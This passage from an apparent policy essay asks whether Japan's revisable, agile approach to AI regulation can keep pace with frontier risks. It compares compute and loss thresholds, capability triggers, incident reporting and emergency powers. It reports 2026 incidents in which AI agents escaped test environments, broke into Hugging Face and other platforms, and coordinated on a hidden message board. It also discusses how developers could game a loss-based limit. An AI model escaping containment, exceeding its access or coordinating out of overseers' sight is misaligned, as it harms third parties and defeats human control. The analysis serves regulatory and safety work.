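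The draft would change the goals of regulation as well as the method. The Act asked companies to cooperate with a national policy of promoting AI, while the draft would make protection from certain catastrophic harms a legal duty in its own right. In METI's terms, such a change belongs to the outer loop, which revisits the goals. But the group wrote that the policy of promoting AI to strengthen competitiveness did not need to change, and it left most AI to existing laws and guidelines.

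Shishido's earlier views also point to continuity. In slides dated 23 August 2024, *「AIのリスク」と制度的対応についての意見*, Shishido called for a suitable combination of hard and soft law rather than a choice between them. Shishido doubted that Japan could write a general AI law without regulating too much or too little, because people had not yet used AI enough to discover its problems. Shishido instead recommended adapting each industry's laws, adding rules for risks common to many uses, and repeatedly checking in an agile way whether the whole system worked.

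Shishido also argued that hard law does not necessarily harm innovation, since much depends on its content and how officials apply it, and that soft law can do harm too if it is vague or unsuitable. The outline fits these views well because it combines a narrow law for a few severe risks with other rules for everything else. But Shishido had called for measures against systemic risk, such as AI audits, for providers of general-purpose AI, and the outline contains no audit requirement.

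Shishido's two roles show that someone closely involved in METI's model could support binding duties without changing position. They are weaker evidence that the model caused the move to binding duties, because Shishido was one of seven members, Cabinet Office officials prepared the draft, and a chair who helped develop a theory is likely to produce proposals that fit it.

Another weakness in the claim that the outer loop worked is that almost any decision could fit the model. This happens if a law without penalties counts as agile because the government may revise it, and one with penalties because the government did. A fairer test is whether the government said beforehand what evidence would lead to binding rules, collected that evidence and let others examine it. Japan did not set such a test when it passed the Act, and it has not published the details of the failed investigations, so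 outsiders cannot check how far evidence from the voluntary system drove the revision.

The same problem could recur in the three combinations that stay under existing laws and guidelines. Since August, another expert group has been reviewing the risks listed in the AI Guidelines for Business. 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026) reported that officials did not make their explanatory papers public at any of the three meetings. The AI strategy panel has planned a working group on indicators, which could eventually supply better evidence. But the figures from the panel's October meeting reported in 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026) included rates of generative AI use, which were 8.9% in medicine and care and 12.4% in logistics and transport. The government cannot determine from adoption figures when a guideline has failed and a legal duty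 should replace it.

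## Whether repeated revision can keep up with frontier AI risks

Better indicators would help the Japanese government only if it could act on them before a danger grew too large to control. METI's model relies on learning from experience, which can work for self-driving cars. If one brakes too late, someone may be hurt, but the maker can find the fault and update every other car. After a serious failure of a frontier AI system, there may not always be a chance to fix the fault and try again.

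### When learning by revision works

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, a government can steer it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

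Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can correct later, because mistakes show quickly and are easy to fix. Agile governance applies much the same advice to rules.

According to research on adaptive regulation, a government also has to plan how it will learn. Writing in 2010 about American health, safety and environmental rules, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen used the term "planned adaptation" for programmes that revise rules when knowledge improves and also take steps to produce that knowledge. The US Clean Air Act, for example, requires officials to review national air quality standards every five years, and the existing standards stay binding in the meantime.

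These ideas suggest five conditions under which repeated revision can control a risk:

- Harm shows early, while it is still small.
- People can undo the harm, or at least stop it from continuing.
- Regulators can see what has happened.
- The cycle of revision runs faster than the risk grows.
- Someone has the power to compel a change.

A regulator needs all five. Strong legal powers are little use, for instance, against damage that is already permanent.

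### Whether harm shows early

Some dangers of frontier AI have appeared early. In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that OpenAI described a "hyperfocused" model that combined several methods of attack, including stolen credentials, while trying to solve an internal challenge called ExploitGym. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) records that the models also breached four other platforms, copied data and disrupted services.

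This failure was serious, but far less so than an attack on a power grid. METI's model depends on failures of this kind, which give governments and companies real examples of AI behaving in ways its developer did not intend, while causing harm that society can bear.

Other dangers may come without such warning. If an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon, the first sign could be the attack itself. Developers therefore use tests as a substitute for experience. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, describes one such test, in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack. Only some have access to the model, and the testers measure how much it raises the success rate.

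Such tests are hard to do well. Suppose four of 20 novices succeed with the model and one of another 20 succeeds without it. Even if the model made no difference, chance would put at least four of the five successes in the first group about 17% of the time. Testers need many more people to be confident that the model caused the fourfold difference, which takes time and money. They also have to judge how closely a safe simulation resembles a real attack.

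Tests of hacking ability are easier, because testers can check directly whether an attack works. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which an AI model called GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model identified the weaknesses by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. The test revealed the danger without harming anyone, but people could already download GLM 5.3 because it is an open-weight model.

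### Released weights cannot be recalled

A company that runs a model as a service can change it, restrict it or switch it off. Once the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and neither the company nor a government can retrieve every copy.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how little time there may be to intervene. Moonshot released it on 23 October 2026. Its weights became public 12 days later, on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

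Japan's working group on the AI law held its first meeting between those two dates. If the group had later concluded that 81% was too high, Moonshot could have improved its own service and its next model, but not the copies people had already downloaded. Someone with a copy can also train it further, perhaps restoring some of the ability Moonshot took out.

The lag between closed and open models sets a rough deadline for regulators. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the best open-weight model scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a hacking ability that first appears in a closed model, which its developer can still control, will be available for download about 200 days later. A government cannot withdraw the ability after that, though it can still improve defences and punish attackers.

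Improving defences is valuable. The attacks on Firefox relied on the delay between writing a security fix and delivering it to users, so a browser maker can reduce the danger by delivering fixes faster. Open models can also help defenders. After the July breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). His company depends on open models, but the argument is reasonable for cybersecurity, where defenders can fix the flaws that attackers exploit. It applies less well to biological weapons, because nobody can protect a whole population against one in a few days.

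### What regulators can see

Hugging Face announced in mid-July that it had been hacked. Nearly a week later, OpenAI said its own systems were responsible, according to Tech.co's *AI Models Are Breaking Free*. OpenAI's agents had spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, making thousands of small automated decisions. The public learned of the incident from the victim, and for several days could not have known from the announcement that an AI developer's test had caused it.

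The full story emerged only in late August, when OpenAI published a technical report. By then, outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, had spent six days on OpenAI's premises. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the agents kept coordinating even after finding the answers to the test. An official who relied on public information would not have known any of this for at least a month.

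Companies do not always know what their own systems have done. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its past test runs nine days after the news about Hugging Face, and its AI, Claude, was among the models that reached real systems during tests. A duty to report incidents would not have helped with any that Anthropic had not yet found.

The same review is also good evidence for METI's trust in companies. One developer's disclosure led another to search its records within days, probably sooner than any ministry would have ordered a search. The inner loop of agile governance can run very quickly when a company has the data and a reason to look, but this process started only because an outside victim noticed an intrusion.

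Even invited inspectors face limits on what they can share. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and say where the removals mattered. Anthropic said the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason to keep evidence from competitors, and perhaps from the public, but it would not justify withholding it from a regulator with a legal duty of secrecy.

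Anthropic accepts that outsiders know too little. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several organisations, who would check its safety practices and report incidents. This would be a real improvement at one company, but under a voluntary scheme other developers can decline to do the same.

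### How fast the Japanese loop ran

It is possible to compare the pace of Japan's revision with the pace of AI, though only roughly. The AI Promotion Act took full effect on 1 September 2025, and the working group on amending it first met on 28 October 2026, 422 days later. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many AI tests into one capabilities index. It found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the rise over the 422 days is

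14 × 422 ÷ 365 ≈ 16 points.

On the same index, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and its o1, an early model trained to reason at length, scored 143 in December 2024. Frontier scores therefore rose about as much between the Act and the first meeting as they had from GPT-4 to o1.

The table applies the same rate to other intervals.

| Interval | Days | Rise at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
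| First Basic Plan to second Basic Plan | 203 | 7.8 |
| Act in full effect to the working group's first meeting | 422 | 16.2 |
| OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face to that meeting | 99 | 3.8 |
| First meeting to the outline of a bill | 30 | 1.2 |

Japan took far longer to start revising the law than to draft the outline, which went quickly once the government had decided to act. An agreed trigger for starting a revision would do the most to speed up the cycle, since faster drafting would save at most a few weeks.

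The calculation does not show that Japan was 16 points too late, because the index measures performance on tests, and the danger may rise faster or more slowly than the scores. During the 422 days, the government also wrote two national plans, the second of which included new measures against cyberattacks. The 30-day figure covers only part of the response, because parliament still has to pass the bill and officials still have to write the detailed rules.

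The 14-point rate is uncertain. Epoch AI fitted the trend to models released up to 9 June 2026, so the last few months are a projection. Scores also change when researchers recalculate the index. Lee gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while Mantell and Stewart reported 166. Barry (2026) described a change in the statistical method in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. A two-point difference hardly affects the comparison over 422 days, but it is larger than the whole rise during the 30 days of drafting.

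What matters is how much room there is between the first warning and serious harm. Let g be the yearly rise in capability, T the time in years from a warning to an enforceable change, and M the rise in capability between the warning and the point at which serious harm becomes possible. Revision arrives in time if

g × T < M.

If M were 10 points, Japan would have 10 ÷ 14 of a year, or about 261 days, to notice the warning, decide on a new rule and enforce it. If M were 20 points, it would have about 521 days. Nobody knows the value of M, and it probably differs between cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that escapes control. People who trust revision tend to assume that M is large, while those who want strict rules in advance tend to assume that it could be small, or that there may be no warning at all.

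The pace of AI progress could also change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined data on 13 OpenAI models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so a lower figure is better. On OpenAI's measure, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that improvement on measures of what the models can do had not sped up as much, and that researchers disagreed about why.

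Epoch AI's index also shows some sign of faster progress. Bogaart and colleagues reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. The earlier trend pointed to about 168 for that week, with a range of roughly 164 to 174 for the next leading model. One score at the top of the range is weak evidence that progress has sped up. But if g doubled, the time available for revision would halve, and the cycle of regulation would not automatically speed up in response.

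### Who can compel a change

In a 2025 CSIS paper, Habuka expected the government to avoid demanding too much information from companies when advising them. The draft amendment's orders and penalties would go much further and help meet this condition for companies that offer services in Japan.

It would not help much beyond that. The July breach began inside an American company's test environment and harmed another company abroad. American authorities were better placed to act, and the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) records an investigation by the state of Alabama. If a model's weights are open, there may be nobody a regulator can order to act.

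Developers can stop their own work much faster than a government can stop it. Axios reported in July that OpenAI paused a model before release after the model escaped from its closed test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. But a developer that pauses voluntarily can also decide when to resume.

### Why fixed thresholds age

The evidence so far supports stronger powers and faster action, but it does not support detailed rules that are hard to change, because the most common way of deciding which models a law covers is already becoming outdated.

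According to 日本時事新聞, papers for the working group's first meeting noted that the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training takes 10^25 operations, and that state laws such as California's define a frontier model as one trained with at least 10^26. This measure is appealing because a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts, and an inspector can check the figure without having to agree on what counts as dangerous.

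Better methods, however, let developers reach the same ability with less computing. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10^26 operations. A developer could therefore lead the field with a model that falls below California's threshold.

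Suppose, as an illustration, that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. An ability that requires 10^26 operations today will require 10^25 after

1 ÷ log₁₀(3) ≈ 2.1 years.

A law that covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations would then miss equally capable models trained with a tenth of that compute. The EU's lower threshold would last longer, but it would also cover many models that had become ordinary by then.

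Thresholds based on computing power still have some use. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan had written only about most of the models, and that the largest ones probably used more computing power. If the most dangerous abilities still appear first in the largest models, a threshold can catch those models when they are new. It will be worse at catching smaller models with the same abilities a year or two later.

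Pretraining loss is one possible replacement. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Under such a limit, developers would slow the rise in capability until safety work caught up. This would help revision keep pace by lowering g while leaving T unchanged.

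Loss is also an incomplete measure, because it does not capture what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for completing tasks. Radar Digital gave the example of Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capabilities index. A limit on loss alone would have treated them as equal. Kaplan also warned that such a limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

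Developers could also cheat a limit on pre-training loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, pointed out that it must be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it seem less capable than it was. The three researchers still thought the limit would be good, though less good than other ways to slow development.

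The remaining option is to test directly for dangerous abilities. Members of Japan's working group leaned toward this, saying that the computing needed would fall and that the law should also classify models by measured ability. Capability tests come closest to measuring what the public cares about. But developers can run the full tests only once a model exists, and a poor test can miss an ability that a determined attacker would find. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds AI safety research, warned that evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

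Each measure fails in a different way, so a law that specifies one of them will probably need amending. This is the best argument for agile governance in AI, stronger than METI's general complaint that statutes are slow. It supports keeping the duty firm and the measure flexible. Parliament can require developers of dangerous models to control specified risks, and let officials update the tests and thresholds each year. The EU's AI Act goes some way towards this by letting the European Commission change the computing threshold and classify a model below it as a systemic risk.

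### Ways to join revision to binding duties

#### Capability triggers

A capability trigger is a rule that takes effect when a model can do something specified in advance. For example, if tests show that a model substantially helps novices make a biological weapon, the developer must add safeguards before releasing it. The Frontier Model Forum reported that some developers already specify such abilities in advance in their safety frameworks and use the test results in decisions about development or release. A law could make these commitments enforceable.

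A trigger's main advantage is that it saves time. People argue about the right response before the danger appears, so afterward they mostly have to test the model and apply the rule. A trigger would also have given Japan the signal it lacked during the 422 days. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can accept the same trigger, because it imposes no new burden if no model ever gains the ability that sets it off.

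The drawback is that this approach depends entirely on the tests. A developer that designs and runs its own tests has a reason to stop looking for risks once the model appears safe. Independent testers reduce this problem, but they need access to the model, skilled staff and perhaps months for a large trial.

#### Incident reports

A duty to report incidents addresses the lack of visibility. A reporting deadline of a day or two could have shortened the period in July when the public knew about the break-in but not its cause.

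The definition of an incident determines which events companies must report. Under Google's proposal to focus on serious harm in Japan, the Hugging Face breach might not have qualified, because the known victims were companies abroad. Reports of near-misses, such as an agent leaving its test environment without doing damage, are the most valuable for learning. Including them would mean many more reports, and officials would need enough technical staff to find the important ones. Companies would also have to search their own records, as Anthropic did, for incidents they had not noticed.

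#### Checks before release

A check before release is most useful when mistakes cannot be undone. For an open-weight model, it is the last chance to change the model before anyone can download it. A government could require the check only for models that exceed a capability threshold, and ask for more evidence if the developer plans to publish the weights.

Checking a model before release delays access for defenders as well as attackers. OpenAI argued after the July breach that models with strong hacking skills can help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. If a check takes 60 days, defenders go without the new model for that time, while a rival developer in another country may release a similar one.

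Checks before release also miss accidents during development. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, so a check on the day of release would have come too late. Japanese officials still planned to decide how the law should treat research and development, according to 日本時事新聞. That decision will determine whether the law covers this kind of accident.

#### Emergency powers

Some members of the working group also raised the possibility of emergency orders for cases that affect public safety. These would let officials suspend a service before examining the details, without first requesting a report or making a recommendation.

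An emergency order is suited to the period between a warning and a new rule, but it is also the easiest of these powers to misuse. Officials would be acting on incomplete information, and a mistaken order could cut off hospitals or security teams that rely on the model. An early expiry date and quick review by a court would limit the damage. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half days, so to issue an order in time, officials would have needed an immediate report and staff ready to act on it.

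The table applies each design to the two main cases from 2026, assuming that a government with authority over the developer had already adopted that design.

| Design | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trigger | Could have required a more secure test environment | Could have required safeguards before publication | Reliable tests are slow and expensive |
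| Incident reports | Could have revealed the cause sooner | Little use until someone misuses a copy | Companies must search their records and officials must sort the reports |
| Check before release | Too late, because the escape happened in testing | The last chance to change the model | Delays useful models too |
| Emergency powers | Could have halted the tests, but not recovered copied data | Could have delayed publication, but not recalled copies | Officials may act wrongly on little information |

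Japan has limited authority over frontier AI developers such as OpenAI and Moonshot, which are based abroad. It can set conditions for services that people in Japan use, but it cannot inspect OpenAI's laboratory in California or stop Moonshot, a Chinese company, from publishing model weights. It would need other governments to adopt compatible triggers for regulatory action and to share incident reports quickly. Japan has spent years promoting cooperation between different regulatory systems, and securing these arrangements may be the most practical use of that work for safety.
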